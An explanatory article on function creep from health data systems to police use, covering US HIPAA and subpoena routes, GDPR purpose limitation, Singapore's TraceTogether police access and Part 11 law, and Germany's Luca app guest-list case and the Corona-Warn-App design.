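# Function creep from health data systems to state surveillance

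## Function creep and the routes from health records to the police

Function creep is the spread of a data system from its original purpose to a different one, usually without a new public decision. Health systems are prone to it because police and immigration officers can use almost everything these systems collect. To treat people and control disease, hospitals, laboratories and public health agencies gather names, home addresses, the times of visits, drug test results, blood samples and, in an epidemic, lists of who met whom. Officials in Singapore, China, Sweden, the United States and elsewhere have obtained such data for purposes that had little to do with health.

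Police access to health records can harm many people besides those whose records officers read. People who expect an officer to see their drug test results or the address they gave a clinic may skip the test or never register. This avoidance is known as a chilling effect, and when the disease is infectious, it also puts others at risk.

### What counts as function creep

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defined function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", or what the system is there to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system becomes a different kind of thing, but each step looks like a small extension of the last. For example, adding a second disease to a health department's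 register of tuberculosis patients only enlarges the register, but giving detectives a login so that they can find suspects' addresses turns it into a police tool, even though the software has barely changed.

The word "creep" implies disapproval, which a new use alone doesn't explain, since many systems are praised for acquiring new uses. Koops objects partly to the change itself and partly to the failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion. On that view, a parliament that openly debates and votes to give the police access to a health register is not engaging in function creep, though its decision may be better or worse than function creep. Real cases are often hard to classify because governments sometimes announce a new use, or legislate for it, only after it has begun.

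An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that this treats creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing from the start. The objection does little to weaken Koops's definition, which concerns what creep is, not how often it happens. But if reuse is normal, the time to ask who else might want the data is before anyone collects them.

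Function creep differs from ordinary lawful reuse, data breaches and emergency disclosures. Ordinary lawful reuse is the most common of these. A hospital that bills an insurer or reports a measles case to the health department uses a record for something other than that patient's treatment, but the law provides for this in advance and most patients could guess that it happens. A lawful use can still be function creep, since police often obtain health data legally and the change in use can go undiscussed. In a data breach, a thief or a careless employee exposes the data, but the system's purpose stays the same. An emergency disclosure is a single act, such as a doctor warning the police about a patient's credible threat to kill someone, and it becomes function creep only if officers come to rely on "emergency" as a routine way to get records. Calling a new use function creep does not prove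 that it is wrong. Some police access may be legitimate, as some of the experts interviewed by Porta (2025), in *What must we consider when sharing health-data with police*, believe.

### The routes

Health data reach the police and other arms of the state in seven main ways.

- Voluntary handover: the holder gives an officer the data because the officer asks, or offers them unprompted. No one has compelled anything, so the decision may rest with a receptionist.
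- Subpoena: a written demand for records. In the United States it can come from a court, from a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges) or from an agency itself, without a judge's prior approval, in which case it is an administrative subpoena.
- Warrant: a judge's prior authorisation to search or seize, given on evidence that someone has probably committed a crime.
- A law that permits or requires sharing: many US states, for example, oblige doctors to report gunshot and stab wounds.
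- An agreement between agencies: one public body undertakes to supply another with records, often in bulk. The patients are not party to it and may never hear of it.
- Purchase: as LeBarron (2026) describes, when officials cannot get data by subpoena or warrant they can buy them from a data broker, a company that compiles and resells personal information.
- Misuse by insiders: an employee with access looks up a patient or passes on a file without authority. US guidance on abortion records, which JD Supra's *Disclosures to Law Enforcement Under HIPAA* summarises, treats such a disclosure as a violation unless a court order or similar mandate compels it, even if the police asked first.

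In the United States, police may be able to get health records with a subpoena instead of a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the third-party doctrine people lose most of that protection for information they have shared with someone else, such as a bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Abortion, Data Privacy, and Law Enforcement Access* (2022) concluded that records from a health care provider would likely fall under the doctrine, so collecting them would not count as a search. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the Fourth Amendment protected a record as long and detailed as the 127 days of phone location history that police had obtained on a suspect. A list of prescriptions looks more like bank records than like that location history. Pharmacies seem to act accordingly. A Los Angeles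 Times column, *How a legal loophole allows antiabortion prosecutors to obtain women's secret health data* (2024), reported that all the pharmacy companies it discussed would release medical records in response to a subpoena, without insisting on a warrant.

### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

European law addresses function creep more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied across the European Union since May 2018, includes a rule called purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must have specific, explicit and legitimate purposes when it collects data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose.

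The GDPR forbids new purposes only if they are incompatible with the original one. Article 5 treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible, subject to safeguards. For other new purposes, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to weigh the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. A hospital that studied last year's appointments to plan its staffing would easily pass this test. A hospital that volunteered the same appointments to detectives looking for suspects would do badly on nearly every factor, because the purposes have no real link, the patients came in confidence, the GDPR gives health data special protection, and the patients could be prosecuted.

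However, the test does not apply where the person consents, or where a national or EU law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to safeguard an aim listed in Article 23, such as national security or the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime. For the same aims, Article 23 also lets legislatures restrict people's GDPR rights, such as the right to know who has received their data. Such a law must respect the essence of fundamental rights and should specify, where relevant, which data it covers, how long the recipient may store them and what prevents abuse. So a hospital that obeys a valid order under its country's code of criminal procedure does not break purpose limitation.

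A separate EU directive on law enforcement governs what the police do with the data once they have them. Jasserand-Breeman's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Reprocessing of biometric data for law enforcement purposes*, examines whether people lose safeguards when their data pass from the GDPR's rules to the directive's.

Purpose limitation therefore restrains a health agency that wants to help the police much better than it restrains a prosecutor with statutory powers. Stopping the prosecutor requires a statutory bar, a law that forbids specified uses of a dataset and overrides other powers, such as the general police power to demand evidence.

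### What HIPAA lets American providers disclose

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which are health plans, billing clearinghouses and most doctors and hospitals, and to the contractors who handle data for them. They generally need the patient's authorisation to share an identifiable record, except for treatment, payment and running the health service. Section 164.512 of Title 45 of the federal regulations lists further exceptions, which permit disclosure but do not require it. A provider must disclose a record only if something else compels it, such as a warrant, a subpoena or a state law on reporting gunshot wounds, and may otherwise refuse.

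Paragraph (e) covers court and administrative proceedings. A provider may release whatever a judge's order expressly authorises. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without such an order, the text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) normally requires the lawyer to show reasonable efforts either to notify the patient, who then has time to object, or to secure a protective order. A protective order bars any use of the records outside the case and requires their return or destruction when the case ends.

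Paragraph (f), on law enforcement, is looser. A provider may comply with a warrant, court order or grand jury subpoena without anyone notifying the patient. It may also comply with an administrative subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, if the information is relevant and material to a legitimate inquiry, the request is specific and limited in scope, and de-identified data would not suffice. Even without legal process, a provider may give limited details to an officer who requests them to identify or locate a suspect, fugitive, witness or missing person, including name and address, date of birth, social security number, blood type, type of injury, time of treatment and distinguishing features such as tattoos. The provider may not release DNA, dental records or tissue samples under this provision. Further exceptions cover crime victims, suspicious deaths, crimes on the provider's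 premises and medical emergencies elsewhere.

A provider is supposed to give police only the minimum necessary information, except where a law requires the disclosure. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that the provider may, when reasonable, rely on the officer's account of what that minimum is. In 2024 HHS added special privacy protection for reproductive care, but a federal court in Texas struck down most of it on 18 June 2025, according to HHS's fact sheet on the *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy*.

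HIPAA's biggest limit is that it binds particular holders of data rather than the data themselves, so protection ends when a record passes to a body outside the rule. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Privacy Rule*, a guide for police officers, lists employers, child protective services and most state and local police among the bodies that need not comply. Such a police department can pass a lawfully obtained hospital file to another agency without violating HIPAA, though state law might prohibit it. Records also lose HIPAA's protection when a hospital sends them at a patient's request to an app outside the rule, according to 2019 HHS guidance on health apps. Other law may still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points app makers to the statute it uses against unfair and deceptive business practices, but the Congressional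 Research Service found no bright-line ban there on giving data to the police. The Privacy Act of 1974 allows federal agencies to disclose records they hold to law enforcement when the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the records and the purpose.

HHS acknowledged in its commentary on the rule, reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, that information loses protection once it leaves the covered entities and their associates. It called for comprehensive federal legislation to close the gap.

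### Five questions to ask of any system

Laws and technical designs differ so much between countries that it helps to ask the same questions of each: who holds the data, who can read them, what law allows or forbids their use, how long the holder keeps them, and who learns when someone accesses them.

A hypothetical clinic keeps an appointment list with each patient's name, phone number, visit time and doctor. In June, a detective investigating an assault on the street outside wants to know who came in on one afternoon in March. The clinic stores the list on its own computer, where any receptionist can open it, and deletes nothing. The law allows disclosure under a subpoena and doesn't require anyone to tell the patients. The detective gets forty names, including those of patients who were seeing the addiction specialist, and none of the forty finds out.

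How a detective can get a clinic's appointment list depends on who holds it and who can read it. If a booking company holds the list, the detective can go to the company, and the clinic may never have the chance to object. If the company stores only an encrypted copy that the clinic's director alone can decrypt, the company has nothing useful to surrender, and the police must persuade or compel the director. If each appointment is readable only on the patient's own phone, no one holds a key to the whole list, and the detective would have to approach forty patients without knowing who they are.

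A statutory bar on police use would defeat even a warrant for as long as the legislature kept it in place. With a thirty-day retention period, after which the holder destroys the data, a detective searching in June would find nothing from March, even if the law had changed by then. A duty to notify patients afterwards would not take any names off the detective's list, but it would give the forty people on it a reason to complain, and perhaps a case to bring, before the next detective asked.

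## Singapore: police use of TraceTogether

Singapore's Government Technology Agency and Ministry of Health launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020 to trace Covid-19 contacts. The app used Bluetooth to log which other users had been nearby. It stored these logs on people's own phones, but the police could still gain access to them because the state held the key needed to read them. For nine months the government promised to use the logs only for contact tracing. In January 2021, it told Parliament that the police could demand them too.

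### How TraceTogether recorded contacts

The app ran on a protocol called BlueTrace, which *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Ahmed, Michelin et al., 2020) describes in detail.

1. The user registered a mobile number with a central server, which checked the number by texting it a one-time code.
2. The server sent the phone temporary identifiers. Each was the user's identity, encrypted with a secret key that only the server held. Each lasted about 15 minutes, so a stranger who picked up the signals could not follow one phone for long.
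3. When two users' phones came close, they swapped identifiers, along with the phone model and transmission power. Each phone stored what it received, with the time and the strength of the signal on arrival. The phones did not exchange names or numbers.
4. The log stayed on the phone. The app deleted entries after 21 days at first, according to a launch factsheet from Smart Nation (2020), the government's digital programme, and later after 25.
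5. If the user tested positive, a health official asked for the log and issued a code, which the user entered to upload it.
6. The server decrypted every identifier in the upload and matched it to a phone number. From the signal strengths and times, it estimated how close the two people had been and for how long. Officials then contacted those at risk.

TraceTogether used centralised contact tracing, in which a health authority's server can work out who met whom. Within days of the launch, Cho, Ippolito and Yu pointed out in *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19* (2020) that the app hid users from one another but not from the government. They added that the state could in theory track people's movements by placing Bluetooth receivers in public, though they saw no reason to doubt the developers' statement that they did not do this. In decentralised contact tracing, the phones do the matching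 and no server learns who met whom. Under the design in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020), users keep their privacy even if someone seizes the server.

The police could obtain TraceTogether data without holding the key themselves. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, lets an officer issue a written order, without a judge's warrant, for any data the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. Malay Mail (2021) reported that a user who received such an order would have to surrender the token or upload the log with a PIN. The state could then identify the phone number of everyone the user had been near.

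A TraceTogether log showed whom a user had been near and when, but not where. Locations were recorded by SafeEntry, a separate system in which people checked in on entering shops, schools and workplaces. According to a Smart Nation summary of data safeguards, SafeEntry stored each check-in on a government server for 25 days. The police could therefore get a record of a person's visits from the government without approaching that person.

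### From "only contact tracing" to police access

Officials made the early promises without qualification. Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore contact tracing* quotes the original website as saying that "the data will never be accessed" unless a user tested positive. South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens* reports that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, told a briefing on 8 June 2020 that the data were "only used for contact tracing".

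From June 2020 the Ministry of Manpower (MOM) required everyone living in a workers' dormitory, and many foreign workers in the construction, marine and process industries, to have the TraceTogether app, according to its *New Resources to Provide Better Care for Migrant Workers*. That October MOM (2020) announced more than 450,000 wearable BluePass tokens for migrant and local workers in the same settings. Users could ask the government to delete their data from its servers only if they had never tested positive. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that 47% of migrant workers had tested positive by mid-December. Migrant workers, who had the least choice about joining, were therefore the least likely to be able to have their data removed.

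Everyone else joined slowly, and the government made 70% take-up a condition of the next stage of reopening. While it was pressing people to sign up, Balakrishnan learned that his promise was wrong. According to his later account to Parliament, reported by the Singapore news site Mothership (2021), a member of the public asked him in late October 2020 whether he was certain that the police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied, and that the police had already made one request. Nobody corrected the promise while ministers debated whether to exempt the data. Take-up rose from around 50% in early December to 70% on 21 December, according to figures opposition leader Pritam Singh gave in Singh (2021), *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*. Singh noted that some Singaporeans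 suspected the government of holding the information back until take-up reached 70%. Balakrishnan replied that he had nothing to hide and had always meant to return to Parliament.

On 4 January 2021, in reply to an MP's question, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, disclosed that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data, for criminal investigations" (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. On 5 January, Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC", referring to the Criminal Procedure Code (Balakrishnan 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, in a statement on the digital development ministry's website (MDDI 2021, *Upcoming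 Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*).

If Balakrishnan's account is right, nobody decided to make TraceTogether a police tool. The police power predated the app and automatically applied to its data.

The one police request concerned a murder in May 2020, the Punggol Field case (MustShareNews, *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*). Tan told Parliament that it produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app (Tan 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). When an MP asked when the police first accessed the data, Tan gave the month of the murder but not the date of the request, so it is unclear whether the request came before Balakrishnan's June promise.

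### Part 11 of the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act

Parliament passed the new law on 2 February 2021, one day after the government introduced it. It added a Part 11 to Singapore's temporary pandemic Act, covering TraceTogether, SafeEntry and BluePass. Under the text in Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies could use identifiable tracing data only for contact tracing. The police could not order, search for or seize the data except to investigate or prosecute an offence in one of seven categories:

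- unlawful use or possession of firearms, dangerous weapons, explosives or corrosive substances
- terrorism offences
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the escapee is likely to cause imminent harm to others
- kidnapping, abduction or hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape.

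For every other offence, Part 11 barred disclosure, overriding any other written law that required or allowed it, including section 20. A person who received an order outside the seven categories could lawfully refuse it. An official, contractor or police officer who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The existing law on government data capped fines at S$5,000. Part 11 also covered data collected before it passed, and only Parliament could lengthen the list of offences. Once the minister decided that a system was no longer necessary against Covid-19, its administrator had to stop collecting data and delete what it held as soon as reasonably practicable.

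The law left the police to decide whether a case fell within the list. In Lim (2021), *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party argued that the investigator alone should not make this decision. She also noted that the words "such as" left the limits of the last category open. Tan answered that the category covered only rape and sexual assault by penetration. He promised that an officer of at least inspector rank would make each request, that the Criminal Investigation Department would approve it, and that the police would log who had opened the data. Part 11 contains none of these safeguards. Tan also conceded that separating the data would not be feasible when one trial covered both a serious and a lesser offence.

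Part 11 also did not require anyone to notify the people whose names the police found. The owner of a surrendered phone would know about the request, but the people whose identifiers were on it would not.

### The argument over access

Ministers argued that TraceTogether data should not be exempt from police powers. Balakrishnan said that bank and phone records are also sensitive, yet police can obtain them under section 20 even where specific privacy laws protect them. He thought it unreasonable to deny police a whole class of data when lives are at stake. He asked MPs which of them would refuse if the parents of a kidnapped child found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. Tan gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which contact data might reveal the rest of the cell before it struck again. Balakrishnan also believed that openness about the rules could secure both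 police access and public participation.

The kidnapping example is the most persuasive of these, but it supports a narrower power than ministers sought. The parents are offering the child's token, and a law could have let the police use it without letting them compel anyone else. But the parents' consent does not settle the matter, because unlocking the token would also identify strangers who had only stood near the child.

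Critics mostly doubted that the data would help. Singh pointed out that the police already had cameras, phone forensics and witnesses, and argued that convenience did not justify risking trust in a pandemic. Lim expected the logs to be patchy, because people switched off Bluetooth or left their tokens at home. *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021) quotes Jonathan Kok, a lawyer, who thought a history of contacts was circumstantial evidence at best. In April 2022 the home affairs minister confirmed that the May 2020 request was still the only one (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). One request is too few to prove the data useless, but it suggests that the police could have done without them.

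Another objection was that police access could harm public health, because people planning minor offences or wanting to avoid being called as witnesses might turn the app off. One MP had said that access was worthwhile if it solved even one serious crime. In *TraceTogether and police investigations* (Giam 2021), Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party asked in reply whether it was worth one undetected cluster of infections. Lim raised fairness to defendants, since a log that could clear a suspect might be deleted after 25 days, before a defence lawyer took the case. Balakrishnan said that people could use their own data in their defence, but they can do so only if the data still exist.

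Lim also cited Australia, which had passed a law barring the police from using its app's data. Tan answered that every country is different and credited Singapore's own model of law enforcement for its safety.

The opposition parties split over the bill. The Workers' Party supported it because it narrowed section 20, under which the police could already seek the data for any investigation. The Progress Singapore Party voted against it because it fell short of the 2020 promise. *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (Fan, 2021) reported that the party's MP Leong Mun Wai urged the government to "keep to its original promise". The bill gave people more protection than existing law did, but less than ministers had told them they had.

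### Uptake, trust and tracing speed

Few users left TraceTogether after the disclosure. Take-up stood at 78% of residents in early January 2021 and passed 80% by 1 February. Balakrishnan said that 350 people asked the government to delete their data in that month, while 390,000 joined. About 5,900 users left the programme at their own request between January 2021 and April 2022, according to Teo (2022), *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, or roughly one in a thousand of the nearly six million people registered by February 2022.

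These figures are a poor measure of trust, because people increasingly needed the app or token to enter public places. In *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, Chow, Lim and colleagues (2023), who include health ministry and government technology staff, attribute the high take-up partly to those entry rules. Uploading a log after a positive test remained voluntary, and only 52% of infected people with a registered device did so between August 2021 and February 2022. Chow and colleagues suggest pandemic fatigue and fewer calls from health officers as reasons. They had no upload rate from before January 2021, so their data cannot show whether fear of the police played a part.

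Evidence on attitudes is just as thin. In a November 2020 survey that CSIS cites, 68% of Singaporeans had high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Published accounts of the episode give no comparable figure from after the disclosure to show whether confidence fell, so a chilling effect is plausible but unmeasured.

The benefit at risk was faster contact tracing. The government said in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average tracing time from four days to under one and a half. Chow and colleagues repeat nearly the same figures but cite only a personal communication for them. They themselves measured a smaller gain in a later period. Automatic warnings reached contacts 18.3 hours after officials registered a case, compared with 28.1 hours when staff traced contacts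 by hand with the app's help. Manual tracing was more precise, though, as 12.5% of the contacts staff quarantined later tested positive, compared with 3.6% of those flagged by the app alone.

### Deletion and repeal

Three years after the law passed, the government shut both systems down. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) states that all the tracing data had been deleted by 1 February 2024, except for the data from the May 2020 murder case. The police will keep those data indefinitely because they may have to disclose them if someone challenges the conviction or sentence many years later, which could help a convicted person as well as the prosecution. This departs from what Balakrishnan told Parliament in 2021. According to Mothership, he said that investigation data would be deleted once criminal and court proceedings were over. Part 11 did not prevent the police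 from keeping the data, since its deletion duty covered the systems' own data and the copies that agencies used for contact tracing, but not police case files. The government did not say whose data these are, but they presumably belong to someone other than the suspect, who did not have the app.

In March 2024 the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, told Parliament that the government would repeal Part 11 as well, because the data were gone and the next pandemic might call for different tools. He said the government would return to Parliament to pass a law for any future system "if necessary" (Ong, 2024, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*). Singapore's law would offer little other protection. It recognises no right to privacy, and its main data protection statute does not apply to the public sector (Chan, 2026, *Legal preparedness in implementing digital contact tracing apps*). Unless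 Parliament legislates before the next tracing app appears, police will be able to use section 20 to obtain that app's data, as they could with TraceTogether's.

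## Germany: the Luca check-in app and the Corona-Warn-App

TraceTogether left its users exposed because the state held the key to the data and the law let the police demand them. Germany had safeguards against both problems, but police in Mainz still obtained a guest list in late 2021 from Luca, a check-in app that several German states adopted. Since November 2020, a federal law had reserved the contact lists kept by restaurants and other venues for tracing infections, and Luca needed two separate parties to decrypt a guest's details. The federal government's Corona-Warn-App was subject to the same data protection law, but it collected no names, so there was no guest list for the police to request.

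### How Luca recorded guests

State rules required restaurants, bars and event organisers to record their visitors so that the local health department could reach the other guests if one tested positive. Many venues used paper forms. Luca replaced the form with a QR code on the guest's phone. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the rapper Smudo helped develop Luca so that bands could perform live again. Venues had to delete the records after four weeks. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI, 2022) reminded them of this after the duty to collect contact details ended there in February 2022.

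*Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* (Stadler, Lueks and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs how the system worked from the security documents its developers had published.

1. A new user entered a name, address and phone number. The phone sent them to Luca's central server in encrypted form and kept the key that would open them.
2. At a restaurant, the app displayed a QR code containing the user's identifier and that key, both encrypted so that only a health department could read them. All the health departments, more than 400 of them, shared the key for this layer and replaced it daily.
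3. The restaurant's scanner added a second layer of encryption, which only the restaurant could remove, and sent the result to the server with the time of arrival.
4. If a guest later tested positive and agreed to share their visits, the server identified the restaurants concerned. It then sent each owner a request to remove the outer layer from the records for the relevant hours.
5. The health department removed the inner layer, which gave it access to the name, address and phone number of everyone who had been there at the time.

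culture4life, the company that ran Luca's server, stored the check-in records but could not read them in normal operation. The restaurant and the health department could read them only together. In February 2021 Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, endorsed the app and said it met his office's high standard (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *LfDI Stefan Brink unterstützt die Nutzung der „luca“-App gegen Corona*, 2021). The government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern assured the state parliament that officials could read the data only when tracing an infection.

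### The Mainz guest list

On the night of 29 November 2021, a 39-year-old man suffered severe head injuries in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, the capital of Rhineland-Palatinate. He died a few days later. The police wanted to find guests who might have seen what happened.

*Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2023), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, gives the fullest account of what the police did. With the agreement of the Mainz prosecutors, officers asked the health department of the Mainz-Bingen district for the Luca list of guests present at the time. The department sent a password-protected spreadsheet with the details of 48 people, and the police contacted some of them. Officers also took copies of 21 paper contact forms from the restaurant.

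When Kugelmann opened proceedings on 11 January 2022, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) put the number of people in the Luca data at 21, lower than in later accounts, and the press repeated it. That turned out to be the number of paper forms, so the early reports probably attached it to the wrong list.

It is less certain how the health department got the list out of Luca. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) relayed reports that the department had simulated an infection at the restaurant at the request of the police. 9to5Mac, citing the Washington Post, also described police "apparently faking an infection". Neither of Kugelmann's accounts mentions this, so it remains unconfirmed. A simulated infection would fit Luca's design, because tracing normally began with an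 infected guest. Without one, the department would have had to invent a case or ask the restaurant directly. Either way, the restaurant must have unlocked its layer of encryption, but it is unclear whether the owner knew that the names were for the police.

The Local's *German police under fire for using tracing app to find witnesses* (2022) reported that the case caused an outcry when it became public in January 2022, and that the prosecutors apologised and told the press they would not use the data further. Konstantin von Notz, a senior Green politician, warned that people might lose faith in apps that helped to fight the pandemic. Some politicians urged people to delete Luca, which Smudo called irresponsible in the middle of a pandemic. It is not known how many people followed their advice or stopped checking in, so the chilling effect is as hard to measure here as in Singapore.

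### Whether the police acted lawfully

Under section 28a(4) of Germany's Infection Protection Act, contact data collected for infection control could be used only to trace contacts. This barred criminal investigators from using the data for other purposes, because section 160(4) of the code of criminal procedure rules out investigative measures that conflict with a special law on how data may be used. A state regulation repeated the ban. In January 2022 the authorities involved admitted that they had broken the law. Kugelmann found it worrying that prosecutors and health officials had either not known about the rule, which had changed more than a year earlier, or ignored it.

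Two months later the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, came to the opposite conclusion. After reviewing the files, it found that the Mainz prosecutors had been entitled to the Luca data. Herbert Mertin, the state's justice minister, reported this to parliament in *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), but would give the reasons only in a closed session because the investigation was still open.

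The office also approved police use of paper contact lists in three other cases, after weighing the guests' privacy against the seriousness of the crime. Police were investigating an attempted manslaughter in a bar in Trier, another connected with an illegal car race there, and a suspected gang theft in Neuwied. The office objected only in a fourth case, in which a man had made a sexualised insult to a waitress in a Mainz sports bar and the police identified him from the form he had filled in. The Mainz prosecutors had already dropped that case because they considered the data unusable.

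Kugelmann's reading is the more natural one. A rule that data may serve only one purpose leaves no obvious room for weighing competing interests, and the German parliament could have listed serious crimes as exceptions, as Singapore's did. The prosecutors' reading turns the ban into a proportionality test that they apply themselves, and guests cannot know in advance which investigations will pass it. Mertin answered that the courts could decide such cases after weighing the interests, and that the federal parliament could change the act if it wanted a different result.

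In November 2020, a few days after the bar in section 28a(4) took effect, police investigating threats against a witness seized contact data collected in October at a court building in Koblenz. The chief prosecutor's office held that the bar did not cover this earlier data, because state law had governed its collection. A judge had approved the seizure.

In his annual report, published in August 2023, Kugelmann still concluded that the prosecutors had no right to the Luca list or the paper forms, and that using them violated the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their own data. He lodged a formal objection with the justice ministry. Such an objection records a fault but carries no fine, whereas in Singapore an official who misused tracing data risked prison. The Koblenz office reminded the state's prosecutors of the legal conditions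 for access and informed its police chiefs, but Kugelmann and the prosecutors never agreed on what those conditions were.

By then it no longer mattered in practice. Rhineland-Palatinate had stopped requiring restaurants to collect contact details in February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca. From 20 March the rewritten section 28a no longer provided for contact data collection.

### Why two layers of encryption were not enough

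The encryption did keep police from getting Luca data in some places. Culture4life said that it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, which was easier because it could not read the data. Mertin reported that the Mainz case was the only one in the state involving Luca, and that police had used paper lists in all the others. A restaurant could hand over paper lists on the spot, without involving anyone else. Bavaria's police forces told the state parliament that they knew of no case involving Luca.

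But the police could still get a guest list if the health department and the restaurant cooperated, and both could be persuaded. The health department was a public authority used to working with other authorities. The restaurant was used to unlocking records whenever the health department asked, as the system intended. The two keys were therefore much weaker than two independent safeguards, because once the police had persuaded the health department, the restaurant was likely to comply with the department's request.

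Stadler and colleagues had pointed to this weakness eight months earlier. They called the venue owner a "decryption oracle", meaning someone who decrypts whatever arrives without being able to check why, and named law enforcement among those who might want the data. Their main concern was the company running the server. If the company turned malicious, or if hackers or a court order compelled it, it could ask venues to unlock more hours than the health department needed, replace the encryption keys with its own, or alter the software that venues and health departments loaded from it.

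The Mainz case required none of those attacks, because a real health department sent a request through the normal channel. Digital certificates to prove that a health department is genuine, one of the remedies Stadler and colleagues discussed, would have made no difference. Requiring a laboratory-confirmed positive test before releasing records might have helped, but health departments usually handle those results, so a determined one could still have bypassed the check.

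Luca's server also held unencrypted data on how many people were at each venue and when they came and went. Stadler and colleagues showed that its operator could often use a phone's IP address to link one person's visits. They considered paper forms safer in this respect because nobody can search the forms of thousands of restaurants at once. Police in Rhineland-Palatinate turned to paper lists more often than to Luca, but each time they got only one venue's list.

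### How the Corona-Warn-App worked

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health agency, launched the Corona-Warn-App in June 2020. Its design came out of a dispute among European researchers, which *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (Hoepman, 2021) recounts. A consortium called PEPP-PT had proposed a centralised system similar to Singapore's. A group of academics led by Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, broke with the consortium over privacy and published a decentralised protocol, DP-3T. At about the same time, in early April 2020, Apple and Google released a joint specification that was also decentralised.

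The companies' choice mattered because a tracing app has to use Bluetooth in ways that phones normally block, and Apple refused to lift the block for other designs. The German government first backed the centralised approach but switched later that month. Troncoso later co-wrote the analysis of Luca. The analysis unsurprisingly recommends decentralised alternatives, but the Mainz case supports its warning about reuse.

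The scheme, called exposure notification, works as follows.

1. Each day the phone generates a random key and stores it.
2. From the daily key, the phone calculates a new identifier every 10 to 20 minutes and broadcasts it over Bluetooth. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive. As with TraceTogether, the changes stop strangers from following one phone.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the phone's own daily keys for the previous 14 days. In Germany, the user confirmed the result with a QR code from the test or a code from a hotline, which prevented false reports.
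4. Other phones regularly download the uploaded keys, recalculate the identifiers that those keys produced, and look for them among the ones they have stored.
5. If there is a match, the phone estimates the risk from the length of the contact, the strength of the signal and other factors. The app receives the day and a risk score, but not the key or identifier that matched, and warns the user.

In Hoepman's notation, the identifier for time slot *i* on day *d* is *I*(*d*,*i*) = *f*(*K*(*d*),*i*), where *K*(*d*) is the day's random key and *f* is a public formula. With ten-minute slots, a phone uses 144 identifiers a day, so other phones can reconstruct 2,016 identifiers from 14 uploaded keys.

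Unlike a TraceTogether log, the keys an infected user uploaded contained nothing about the people that user had been near, and only the owner of each phone saw whether there was a match.

From April 2021 the Corona-Warn-App also had a venue check-in. Guests scanned a QR code displayed by the restaurant, and their phones stored the place and time. If a guest later tested positive and chose to share the visit, the app uploaded it without a name and warned others who had checked in at the same time. The restaurant never had a list of guests, so the check-in could not satisfy rules requiring restaurants to collect names and addresses, and it could not replace Luca where those rules applied.

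### The same police request to each system

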